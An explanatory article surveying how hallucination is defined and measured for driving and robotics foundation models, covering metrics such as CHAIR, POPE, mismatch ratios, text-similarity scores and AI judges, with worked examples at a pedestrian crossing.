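# Metrics, datasets and simulators for measuring hallucination in driving and robotics models

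## What counts as a hallucination when a model drives a car or controls a robot?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is output that looks sound but has no support in the model's input or in the world it describes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. It later spread to chatbots. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it in the sense most people now know, a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence.

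Hallucination is harder to define for cars and robots because a steering command contains no factual claims. Foundation models (models trained on broad data at scale and then adapted to many tasks) now describe traffic, plan household chores and output steering or arm movements. Sometimes they act on "ghost objects", which are not really there. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) links ghost objects to phantom braking, sudden swerving and collisions. Researchers agree that a ghost object is a hallucination, but they disagree about whether the term also covers a pedestrian the model overlooks or a planned path that runs through a wall.

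### Four kinds of model at one crossing

A car approaches a pedestrian crossing by day. One person has stepped onto the crossing from the right. Another car is parked on the far side, and the road is otherwise empty.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text, such as "one pedestrian crossing, one parked car". Another part of the vehicle has to act on that answer. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025) describes older perception networks as performing one fixed task, such as detecting cars, which they learn from a closed set of labels. Such a network can report a car that isn't there, but it can't report a dog unless its labels include dogs. A VLM can name anything it has words for, so it can invent many more kinds of objects. *VLMine* (2024) quotes a VLM's description of a busy street in which a dog is "crossing the street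 along with the group of pedestrians". There was no dog, and invented dogs were typical of that model's errors on busy streets.

A language-model planner receives a text description of the scene, produced by another component, and returns steps or goals. In the household experiments in *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the planner receives a list of objects with their states and returns goals, which other software then turns into movements. At the crossing, a driving planner might return "brake, wait until the pedestrian is clear, drive on". If the description leaves out the pedestrian, the planner's answer can be consistent with its input and still send the car into her.

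A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and outputs movements. For a car, the output is usually a path, given as a row of points the car should reach over the next few seconds. If the car should stop at a crossing, the points bunch together before it. Some driving VLAs also write out brief reasoning before they produce the path. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests two such families, ORION and Alpamayo. Many recent robot VLAs start from random noise and turn it into a stretch of motion, guided by the images and the instruction. In the same kitchen, with the same instruction, the model can therefore produce a good grasp from one sample of noise and a bad one from the next.

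A world model predicts what will happen after a given action, often as video. Developers can use it to test a manoeuvre before a car performs it. Given the crossing as its starting frame and "keep speed" as the action, it should show the car closing on the pedestrian. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) distinguishes three ways this can fail. The model's internal copy of the starting frame may be wrong before prediction begins, with the pedestrian missing, for example. The video may not depend on the action, so that it shows the car stopping whatever the command. Small errors may also build up from step to step until the scene could no longer have followed from the first frame.

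### One broad definition and several narrow ones

*Hallucination Detection in Foundation Models for Decision-Making* (Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, 2025), a survey in *ACM Computing Surveys*, proposes a single definition meant to fit question answering, planning and control. It defines a hallucination as an output that could pass as plausible but "conflicts with constraints or deviates from desired behavior in actual deployment" or is irrelevant to the task. The table applies each of the definition's four characteristics to the crossing and to a robot that makes sandwiches.

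| Characteristic | What an evaluator checks | At the crossing | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Hard constraints that the output must never break | The path enters the crossing while the pedestrian is on it | The plan calls for a knife that the gripper cannot hold |
| Desirability | Soft constraints, scored by a cost or reward | The car stops in time but brakes far harder than it needs to | The robot takes forty steps where ten would do |
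| Relevancy | Whether the content stays within a set of topics | The answer to "is the crossing clear?" goes on to praise the architecture | The plan adds a song to play during lunch |
| Plausibility | Likeness to normal outputs, rated by a critic function | "A cyclist is crossing from the left" reads like any correct caption, with no cyclist in sight | "Add the cheese, close the sandwich" reads like a sound recipe in a kitchen without cheese |

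An output is wrong when it fails on compliance, desirability or relevancy, and a wrong output that is also plausible is likely to fool someone. The survey does not make clear whether obvious gibberish counts as a hallucination, and its practical advice lets developers drop any characteristic they do not need, including plausibility. A path has no grammar, so the nearest equivalent of plausibility is probably resemblance to ordinary driving.

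Most experiments use a much narrower definition. The most common one counts mentions of things that are absent, which is also the basis of two standard measures, CHAIR (the share of mentioned objects that are not in the scene) and POPE (yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present). *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) defines its hallucination rate as the fraction of mentioned object classes that are absent from each image, averaged over images. It measures missed objects separately with a critical omission rate, the share of images in which the model leaves out at least one safety-critical class that is present.

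*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026) counts any difference between the model's list of objects, L, and the correct list, G, as a hallucination, whether the model invents an object, misses one or gets the number of objects wrong. The total is H = |L∖G| + |G∖L|, the number of entries only in L plus the number only in G. Dividing H by |G∪L|, the size of the two lists merged, gives a rate between 0 and 1.

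Four possible answers at the crossing show how far these scores can part.

| The model's answer | Absent-object rate | Critical omission | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, car | 0 | No | 0 |
| Pedestrian, car, bicycle | 1/3 | No | 1/3 |
| Car | 0 | Yes | 1/2 |
| Car, bicycle | 1/2 | Yes | 2/3 |

The answer "car" is the most likely to get the pedestrian killed, but it names only something that is there, so it contains no hallucination under the absent-object definition. Under the mismatch definition, it is a hallucination, and a worse one than the imaginary bicycle.

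The choice can even reverse a ranking. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ran three VLMs on 1,000 daytime images from nuScenes, a public dataset of urban driving. GPT-4o invented 154 objects and overlooked 2,123, while GPT-4.5-preview invented 252 and overlooked 1,591. By inventions alone GPT-4o is the better model. By the mismatch rate it is the worse one, at 50.8% against 41.0%. (The third model, the open-weight LLaVA, did worst on every count, with a rate of 73.3%. All three are well behind the models of late 2026, so the figures say more about the definitions than about current systems.)

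*RoadscapesQA* (2026), a set of questions about Indian roads, treats overcounting as hallucination, along with false "yes" answers and descriptions whose wording is too far from the reference. By this definition, a model hallucinates if it reports three pedestrians where there are two, but not if it reports only one. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues would count both errors as hallucinations.

None of this works for a VLA that outputs only movements, because its output contains no nouns to check. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) therefore defines an action hallucination as an action that violates physical or environmental constraints, such as moving an arm through a solid obstacle or beyond its joint limits. A validity function f(s, a) equals 1 if action a, carried out from state s, respects these constraints, and 0 if it does not. The hallucination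 rate in a given state is the probability that the model draws an action with f = 0. The paper also defines a wider category, plan hallucination, which also includes valid sequences of actions that never reach the goal. For example, if a car stops correctly for a pedestrian and then never moves again, that is a plan hallucination but not an action hallucination.

One case from *HEAL* counts as a hallucination under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. Language-model planners were told to turn on a washing machine in a home that had none. Instead of rejecting the task, models used what was available, for instance by turning on the shower. *HEAL*'s definition requires an object or state that the scene does not support, so this plan does not count, because the shower exists and can be on. *HEAL* uses the case to warn that a clean score does not guarantee a correct plan. Under the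 definition of Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell, the plan is a hallucination because it departs from the desired behaviour while looking like an attempt at the task.

### Is every error a hallucination?

The hard-braking car in the first table shows the problem with the broad definition. If an uncomfortable stop counts as a hallucination, almost any driving error does too, and the word means the same as "mistake".

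Liu and colleagues want to separate hallucination from other failures. They count an output as a hallucination only if it implies at least one claim that is false in a stated reference world. A model with a correct picture of the world that picks a bad action has made a planning error, and one that answers confidently because its training rewarded confident answers has an incentive problem. Suppose a vision-language-action (VLA) model drives into a pedestrian at a crossing. If it wrote "the road is clear", it hallucinated. If it wrote "pedestrian ahead" and drove on anyway, it made a planning error. The injury is the same in both cases, but engineers need to fix different faults, which a single error count would not distinguish.

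The case for the broad definition is that somebody has to decide whether the car may go on the road, and injury matters most to that decision. Chakraborty, Ornik and Driggs-Campbell widened the term because definitions from question answering and image captioning did not cover the failures that researchers were reporting in planning and control. The shower is a good example of a failure those definitions miss.

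The narrow view is also hard to apply because a predicted path does not show what the model perceived. When a VLA outputs a row of points running through the pedestrian, we cannot tell from the points alone whether the model failed to register her or registered her and planned badly. Its written reasoning can help only if that reasoning is connected to the movement. Nguyen and colleagues tested this connection by swapping in their own text. In ORION, a genuine piece of the model's reasoning that led to braking shortened the predicted path by 0.44 m on average, while the single word "depicts", repeated over and over, shortened it by 0.85 m. The effect of ORION's sentences on its driving therefore does not come from their meaning. In Alpamayo v1.5, the meaning did matter. With a real pedestrian near the kerb, the car always stopped when no text was inserted, but it hit the pedestrian in all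 four runs with "road is clear, accelerate" forced into its reasoning.

So a false sentence can cause collisions in one model and have little effect on what another does. For judging safety, the broad definition seems the right starting point because it applies to any output, including a path with no accompanying text. Liu and colleagues' distinction is then worth making wherever the evidence allows it. A reader cannot safely compare two "hallucination rates" without checking which errors each one includes.

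### Metric, ground truth and setting

A hallucination score has three parts. The metric is the formula that turns outputs into a number. The ground truth is the labels or simulator state that evaluators check the outputs against. The setting is the dataset, simulator or real place in which the model runs. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators also state what the model could see and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

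The labels used as ground truth can be wrong, or can leave out objects that are really there. Because earlier work had reported errors in the labels of driving datasets, Mahawatta Dona and colleagues had two people relabel all 1,000 images by hand. They instructed both the people and the models to leave out pedestrians on sidewalks. A model that mentions somebody waiting at the kerb is therefore scored as inventing an object, although the person is really there. Liu and colleagues would call that a failure to follow instructions. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* compares the model's description of a degraded image with the labels of the original, so the model is scored as omitting a pedestrian even if the degradation has made that pedestrian invisible. This is harsh on the model but fair as a judgement of the car, which still has to avoid the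 pedestrian. Simulators avoid labelling errors because the program holds the exact position of every pedestrian.

The most important distinction between test settings is open-loop versus closed-loop, which *BLUE* (2026) describes in terms of whether the model's own outputs influence future states. In an open-loop test, the model receives fixed recordings, so the next frame is the same whatever it outputs. In a closed-loop test, its actions change what it sees next. Suppose a VLA hallucinates a second pedestrian and brakes. If the human driver in an open-loop recording carried on, the next frame shows the car further down the road, and the evaluator records a small gap between the model's path and the driver's. In a closed-loop test, the car slows, the view changes, and the model must continue from there.

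Nguyen and colleagues measured both versions of this error on Alpamayo v1.5 by inserting a false pedestrian into the model's reasoning on an empty simulated street. In single-step tests, the false text moved the car's predicted position two seconds later back by 0.35 m. When the car drove on the model's predictions with the false text present throughout, it covered 14.9 m less than normal in 5.9 seconds. They consider these effects upper bounds because Alpamayo learned from real footage and the simulator's images were unfamiliar to it. The unfamiliar images also caused problems on an empty suburban road, where the model's reasoning included speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car failed to finish the route in all four trials.

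Open-loop scores partly predict closed-loop driving. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), which tested VLMs such as Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, the rank correlation between the two was 0.66 for tasks about recognising what is in the scene, 0.60 for putting the scene together and 0.42 for higher-level reasoning. A correlation of 0.66 helps in choosing which model to try first, but a model can still describe scenes well and drive badly. *LaWanle* (2026) notes that a common open-loop measure on nuScenes, the distance between predicted and recorded paths, favours a model that simply extends the car's current motion. That approach fails when something is in the way. *LaWanle* cites simulated collision tests with stopped, oncoming and crossing vehicles, in which the driving networks UniAD and VAD crashed in 89% and 93% of runs.

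*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) ran a closed-loop test outside simulation, in which four current general-purpose models steered a real Toyota Corolla at low speed around a 127-metre course of cones. Only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt. One common failure was placing the lane on the wrong side of a line of cones, which is a hallucination under any definition in this field. Another was acting on an old camera frame, which few definitions would include. The car kept rolling while the model computed its next command, so a description that was correct for the frame could be out of date by the time the car steered.

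## How are invented and missed objects counted?

The most direct way to check a description is to compare the objects a model names with the objects that are really there. Any object it names that isn't there is an invention, and any object it leaves out is a miss. The two standard scores of this kind, CHAIR and POPE, come from image captioning, where a program writes a sentence about an everyday photograph. Much of the trouble with using these scores for driving arises because they were designed for captions, which don't steer a vehicle.

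### CHAIR

Before CHAIR, researchers mostly scored captions by how closely they matched sentences that people had written about the same picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, showed the weakness of this with a photograph of a woman talking on a phone. One program's caption said she was sitting on a bench that wasn't there, but it scored higher on two of the three usual metrics than another program's caption that didn't mention a bench.

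Their alternative was CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. It has a version per object and a version per sentence:

CHAIRi = (mentioned objects that are absent) / (all mentioned objects)

CHAIRs = (sentences that mention an absent object) / (all sentences)

The faulty caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, and one of these three objects is invented, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CHAIRs is 1 because its only sentence contains an invented object.

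To compute CHAIR, a program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to map them to one of 80 object types, so that "player" becomes "person". The 80 types come from COCO, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Two-word names need special handling so that "hot dog" isn't counted as a dog. For the ground truth, Rohrbach and colleagues combined the outlines that annotators had drawn around objects with the objects that people had mentioned in their own captions. Using either source alone made CHAIR too high, because annotators had outlined dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people writing captions left out many things that were in plain view.

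In their tests of captioning models from that period, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object. They also asked online workers to rate captions for 500 images. Adding CHAIR to CIDEr, one of the usual scores, raised its correlation with the workers' ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. The gain is small, but it suggests that people mind invented objects that the older scores fail to penalize.

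Rohrbach and colleagues chose not to count missed objects because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to mention everything. But they suggested that later work should look at measures that include important objects a caption misses.

### POPE

A model's CHAIR score depends on how the prompt is worded. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early VLM, for "a short caption" and got a CHAIRi of 10.5%. When they asked for "a brief description", the answers were about 40% longer and CHAIRi rose to 18.8%. MultiModal-GPT scored 11.1% with the first prompt and 18.2% with the second, so the wording also changed which of the two models ranked better.

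They therefore stopped parsing captions and put yes-or-no questions to the model instead. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO images with more than three labelled objects each. Every image comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three sampling methods:

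- **Random:** any object types that are absent from the image.
- **Popular:** the types that are most common in the whole dataset but absent from this image.
- **Adversarial:** the absent types that most often appear alongside the objects in this image.

For a photograph of parked cars on an empty street, random sampling might produce a question about a toaster, popular sampling a question about a person, and adversarial sampling a question about a traffic light. Li and colleagues based the harder versions on their finding that, in captions from the four models they examined, roughly half of the invented objects in an image were among COCO's ten most common types.

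POPE reports five numbers because any one of them can be misleading on its own. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. Precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, so it falls when the model invents objects. Recall is the share of present objects for which the model answers "yes", so it falls when the model misses them. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The share of "yes" answers should be near 50%, because "yes" is correct for half of the questions. A share far from 50% suggests that the model favors one answer regardless of the image.

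| Who answers | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiModal-GPT, adversarial | 50.0% | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| A model that always answers "no" | 50.0% | undefined | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InstructBLIP, random | 88.7% | 85.1% | 93.9% | 89.3% | 55.2% |
| InstructBLIP, adversarial | 74.4% | 67.7% | 93.3% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every adversarial question, so it would have scored the same F1 of 66.7% without the images, even though that score suggests a mediocre model. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, found present objects equally well in both versions. Nearly all of its decline came from answering "yes" about plausible objects that were absent.

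Li and colleagues presented POPE as more stable than CHAIR. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, against 3.22 for its CHAIRi. But LLaVA answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and all four F1 scores were within two points of the score it would get by always answering "yes". This weakens the evidence, because a model that agrees with everything will score about the same however the question is worded.

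Later work on traffic scenes found that models' accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be quite sensitive to wording. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*, asked nine small VLMs "Are there any pedestrians crossing the road?" and then "Do you see any pedestrians currently crossing the road?". With the second wording, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, fell by 33.2 percentage points.

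A better argument for POPE is that models' answers to its questions agree with the captions they write. InstructBLIP answered "no" about 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" about 1,445 and mentioned five of them.

The models in those first tests are long out of date, and newer ones have little room left to improve on the test. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) found that many models scored above 90% both on objects that were present and on objects that were absent. At that level, label errors matter a great deal. Two people relabelled all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were debatable. (One "motorcycle" was a scooter.) Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, typically because annotators had overlooked somebody in the background or behind glass. With the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B dropped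 from first to tenth of 17 models by average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second.

Researchers still use POPE. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) runs all three versions and adds a set built from another photo collection, with one present and three absent objects per image. A model that always answers "no" would be right 75% of the time on that set, so accuracy there needs a different baseline from POPE's. In driving, *DriveHierarchy* includes questions such as whether any pedestrian is visible in the front camera, as well as questions about the number of vehicles.

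A wrong "yes" can also have more than one cause. A model may report a pedestrian because a blurred shape resembles one, or because crossings usually have pedestrians. *DO-Bench* (2026) criticises overall presence scores for combining these errors, and tries to separate those caused by weak visual evidence from those caused by strong expectations about the scene.

### Counting both kinds of error in one scene

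POPE does penalise misses, but only for the objects that somebody chose to ask about. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues ask the model for a complete list instead. Their normalised hallucination ratio is the mismatch rate from the previous section, with L for the model's list and G for the correct one:

H / |G∪L|, where H = |L∖G| + |G∖L|

Both lists keep repeated items, so two cars appear as "car, car" and a model that outputs only one has missed the other. In the merged list G∪L, each type appears as many times as in the list that has more of it.

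Suppose the road ahead contains two cars, a pedestrian and a red light, and the model answers "car, truck, red light". One car and the red light match. The truck is only in L, and the other car and the pedestrian are only in G, so H = 1 + 2 = 3. The merged list (car, car, pedestrian, red light, truck) has five items, so the normalised ratio is 3/5. CHAIRi is 1/3, since one of the three named objects is not in the scene. The missed share, the number of missed objects divided by the number present, is 2/4.

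The table changes one thing at a time.

| What is there | The model's answer | CHAIRi | Missed share | Normalised ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, car, pedestrian, red light | Car, truck, red light | 1/3 | 2/4 | 3/5 |
| Car, car, red light | Car, truck, red light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/4 |
| Car, car, pedestrian, red light | Car, car, red light | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Car, car, pedestrian, red light | Car, pedestrian, red light | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
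| Car, car, pedestrian, red light | Car, truck, pedestrian, red light | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Car, car, pedestrian, red light | Car, car, car, pedestrian, red light | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

CHAIRi does not count missed objects, so it stays at 1/3 if the pedestrian is removed from the road and the model's answer stays the same. The other two measures change. CHAIRi stays at zero when the model reports three cars instead of two, because it only checks whether the image contains a car.

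The normalised ratio counts a misidentified object as two errors. If a model takes the second car for a truck, the formula counts an invented truck and a missed car, giving a ratio of 2/5. Overlooking the pedestrian counts as one error and gives 1/4, so mistaking a car for a truck scores worse than missing a person in the road. Reporting the red light as green also gives 2/5, the same as the harmless confusion over the truck.

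### What three models missed on the streets of Boston

Mahawatta Dona and colleagues used 1,000 nuScenes images, all taken by the front camera of a car driving through Boston by day. They prompted each model to return a comma-separated list of objects, using only the words car, bus, truck, bicycle, motorcycle, pedestrian and traffic light. The model had to include the colour of each traffic light and repeat a word for each further object of that type. Two people relabelled the images by the same rules, and a program matched their lists with the models' lists using a dictionary of synonyms.

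| | LLaVA | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with at least one error | 92.2% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| Invented objects | 1,418 | 154 | 252 |
| Missed objects | 2,862 | 2,123 | 1,591 |
| Inventions as a share of all errors | 33% | 7% | 14% |

All three models missed far more objects than they invented. GPT-4o missed almost fourteen for every one it invented, so counting only inventions would have recorded 7% of its errors. It would also have left out the more serious kind, because in driving, overlooking a cyclist is generally more dangerous than imagining one.

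A Friedman test, which ranks the models against each other on every image, found differences between them that are very unlikely to be due to chance (p far below one in a billion). But the ranking varied considerably from image to image. Kendall's W, which equals 1 when the models rank in the same order on every image, was 0.40.

The number of misses calls for some caution because one rule was to leave out objects that "aren't clearly visible", and a model may apply that rule differently from a person. Some misses could be distant cars that the model detected but left out as too unclear. The totals also give missing the ninth car in a queue the same weight as missing a cyclist beside the bonnet. The annotators reported perfect agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 1), but each had labelled half of the images and then checked the other's half. Checking existing labels tends to produce more agreement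 than labelling from scratch. Neuhaus and Hein let their labellers mark objects as ambiguous and found many unclear cases in ordinary photographs.

The images also contained no night driving or bad weather. The counts show how lopsided errors can be, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model would make them. (The same paper also tries a check that needs no labels, in which one model judges the consistency of another's answers.)

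### Words that name an object without claiming it is there

A fixed vocabulary makes matching easy. When a model writes freely, the program has to identify which words refer to objects, and a synonym list catches only some of them. OpenCHAIR, a later version of CHAIR, uses a language model for this step. According to *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), the score is then no longer limited to COCO's 80 object types. However, it also depends on a second model's judgement.

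Even perfect synonym matching would not prevent every miscount, because a sentence can name an object without claiming it is present. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected captions from five VLMs and separated claims from phrases such as "a bench for people to sit on", "no cars are visible" and "possibly a remote control". CHAIR counted about half of these non-claims as hallucinations.

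Non-claims had little effect on CHAIR's results for older models. In ordinary captions, 1.3% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were non-claims, while 28.2% of its real claims were false. In four newer models, including Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision-2, 4.2% to 5.0% of mentioned objects were non-claims, and 5.7% to 8.9% of real claims were false. CHAIR also detected only 64% to 74% of these models' false claims, compared with 92% of LLaVA-1.5's. If those detection rates hold for ordinary captions, non-claims make up about 2% of the hallucinations CHAIR reports for LLaVA-1.5 and roughly a third of those it reports for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

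A driving model can usefully report "possibly a pedestrian behind the van", but CHAIR counts the pedestrian as an invention if the space turns out to be empty. Hsu and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore improve the score by making a model hedge less, without making it more accurate.

### Short answers, long answers and silence

Output length affects the two versions of CHAIR in opposite ways. One invented object among three gives a CHAIRi of 1/3, but among ten it gives 1/10, so a model can lower its CHAIRi by mentioning obvious objects such as parked cars. Chakraborty and colleagues, who adapted CHAIR and POPE to robot plans in *HEAL*, note that this can unfairly penalise the shorter of two outputs. CHAIRs tends to rise with length because each extra object is another chance for a sentence to include an invented one. To account for these effects, *VIGOR* (2026) reports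 both versions at two output lengths, 64 and 512.

In the extreme case, a model that names no objects invents none. *Visually Dehallucinative Instruction Generation* (2024) therefore reports recall alongside CHAIRs. It also calculates recall a second time, leaving out answers that contain invented objects, so that a model can't score well by naming everything. A model trained on LLaVA's instruction data found 21% of the objects by the ordinary measure but only 7% by the stricter one. With a training set designed to reduce hallucination, the figures were 32% and 30%. The model now both invented and missed fewer objects, which CHAIRs alone could not have shown.

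The normalised ratio penalises missed objects without a second metric. If a road has four objects and the model lists none, H is 4 and the merged list has four objects, so the model gets the worst possible score of 1. If the road is also empty, the formula becomes 0/0, and the evaluator has to decide separately that the empty answer was correct.

### Objects that nobody put on the list

In the experiments above, CHAIR, POPE and the normalised ratio all used a fixed list of object types, while OpenCHAIR did not. A fixed list helps because, as *THRONE* (2024) explains, an evaluator must know for certain that an object is absent before calling it invented. Annotators cannot check an image for every possible object, but COCO's annotators looked for all 80 of its types in every image and, when a type was present, marked at least one example about 99% of the time.

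The Boston experiment used seven object types. Ladders are not among them, so a ladder lying in the lane never enters G, and a model is neither penalized for missing it nor rewarded for spotting it. This matters particularly for VLMs, because much of their appeal over older detectors is that they can name unusual things.

All object types on the list carry the same weight. "Pedestrian" covers both a child running into the road and an adult waiting on a traffic island, and "car" covers both a parked car and one approaching on the wrong side. The critical omission rate described earlier partly addresses this by tracking safety-critical classes separately, but the danger depends on where an object is and what it is doing. An evaluator could weight each error by its likely harm, but this would require information that a list of nouns does not contain.

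### Where the object is, and how far away

The lists don't record positions, so a missed object and an invented one of the same type can cancel out. If a model misses the pedestrian on the left and invents one on the right, its list still contains one pedestrian, and CHAIRi, the missed share and the normalised ratio are all zero.

Distance is easier to add. Theodoridis and colleagues attached a distance to each of their questions, for pedestrians between 5 and 50 metres away, using images from nuScenes and the driving simulator CARLA. They tested nine VLMs with fewer than 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), small enough to run on a computer in a car. When nobody was crossing the simulated road, all nine answered correctly every time, so counting only invented pedestrians in these scenes would give every model a perfect score.

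The nine models did much worse when a pedestrian was present. Averaged over distances, the best of them reached 71.5% on the simulated crossing question, compared with 95.7% for a group of 23 people. For most models, accuracy fell almost linearly as the pedestrian moved further away. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "no" almost regardless of the image and scored 17.3%. It was also the best of the nine at counting pedestrians, with 61.0%, so an inability to see them is unlikely to explain its answers. Its bias was the opposite of MultiModal-GPT's tendency to answer "yes" in 2023, and it would have scored well on a metric that counted only invented objects.

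The low rate of inventions also depended on how the question was worded. On nuScenes images with no people in them, InternVL2.5-2B-MPO wrongly reported people 4.5% of the time when asked "Are there any people in the image?". The figure was 47.5% when Theodoridis and colleagues asked "Do you see any humans present in the image?".

The ground truth is also less reliable at a distance. The nuScenes labels often omit very distant people who are visible on a careful look, which is probably why the human participants were marked wrong on 13% of the images that were supposed to be empty. A model that correctly reports such a person is scored as having invented one.

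## Can text similarity scores and AI judges recognise a false description?

A list of objects leaves out most of what a driving description contains, such as who is moving, who has to give way and why the car should slow down. Evaluators therefore also compare a model's whole answer with a reference answer, usually one that a person wrote or corrected. They can make the comparison with a formula or use a second language model as an AI judge.

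### Counting shared words

BLEU, originally a score for machine translation, first calculates the share of the answer's words that also appear in the reference. It does the same for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference. ROUGE comes from text summarisation and puts more weight on how much of the reference the answer covers. Driving papers often report ROUGE-L, which uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

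Suppose the reference is "there is a pedestrian on the crossing ahead", and two models give the answers below.

| Answer | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "there is no pedestrian on the crossing ahead" | 7/8 | 5/7 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| "someone is walking over the crossing in front" | 3/8 | 1/7 | 0 | 0.38 |

In the first answer, three of the six three-word runs and two of the five four-word runs also match, so BLEU is (7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 2/5)^(1/4), or 0.59. The second answer shares no three-word run with the reference, so its BLEU is zero. Some evaluators add a small constant to avoid such zeros. The false answer, which could get the pedestrian killed, scores higher in every column.

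CIDEr, a score from image captioning, gives more weight to word sequences that are rare in the dataset, which doesn't help much when the decisive word is a common one. *LingoQA* (Marcu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions about short driving videos, gives the example of a model that answered "The traffic lights are showing red" when the reference answer was green. The model's answer scored 329, which is between the averages of two groups of people who answered the same question set (268 and 362). On another question, the same model correctly answered "There are no cars driving in my direction" but scored 0.11, because the reference answer was "None".

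Driving researchers adopted text similarity scores from captioning and question answering, and the scores take almost no time to compute. BLEU took 0.1 seconds on LingoQA's evaluation set, while human ratings took several days. *WaymoQA* (2025) still reports BLEU and ROUGE for open-ended answers about traffic, and *BEV-LLM* (2025) reports them for scene captions.

### Comparing meanings

Both of those papers also report BERTScore, which can give credit for a synonym, so "someone" can partly match "pedestrian". In *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019), a language model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. For each word in the answer, the program finds the most similar word in the reference, then averages these similarities to get precision. Doing the same for each word in the reference gives recall, and the score combines the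 two in the same way as POPE's F1. On the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, BERTScore agreed with human judgements better than existing scores did.

It is still weak on the crossing example, because seven of the eight words in the false answer also appear in the reference. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) traces the problem to BERT, the language model behind many such scores, which tends to predict the same words whether or not a sentence contains "not". BLEURT-20, a related score trained partly on human ratings, gave 0.67 to a negated version of a reference sentence.

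Anschütz and colleagues retrained a small version of BLEURT on sentence pairs that included many negations. On a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, the new score's sensitivity to negation was 0.93, against 0.15 for BLEURT-20. Its sensitivity to changed numbers was only 0.09, against 0.05 for BLEURT-20. A driving evaluator using it would catch a false "no pedestrian" but could easily miss "two pedestrians" where there are three.

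Raw BERTScores can also be high for descriptions that barely match their references. In sample outputs from *Toward Automatic Safe Driving Instruction* (2025), two descriptions with almost no wording in common with their references (BLEU of about 0.5 out of 100) had BERTScores of 0.84 and 0.83, while two much closer ones had 0.91 and 0.92. Some evaluators therefore rescale precision P to (P − b)/(1 − b), where b is the typical score of unrelated sentences, and rescale recall the same way. This spreads the values out but doesn't change their order, so a false answer with higher precision than a true one still has higher precision after rescaling.

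A low similarity score is ambiguous too. *Robusto-2* (2026), which compares people's and VLMs' answers about driving in Lima and New York, found that two answers could score low because they contradicted each other or because they were about different things. It replaced the similarity score with a language model that first checks whether two answers are comparable and then whether they agree.

### What the judge is told

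The main argument for AI judges is that a correct open-ended answer has no fixed wording. A yes-or-no question avoids that difficulty but gives away much of the answer. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving*, tested 25 models on 1,709 dashcam clips, each containing a rare or dangerous event. GPT-5 reported that something unusual or dangerous was happening in 97.8% of the clips, but its explanation matched the actual event in only 46.5%. Since every clip contained an event, a model that always answered "true" would have scored 100% on the first measure. GPT-5 and the other closed model in the test, Gemini 3 Flash, now have successors, but the gap between the two measures is a good reason to check a model's explanation as well as its yes-or-no answer.

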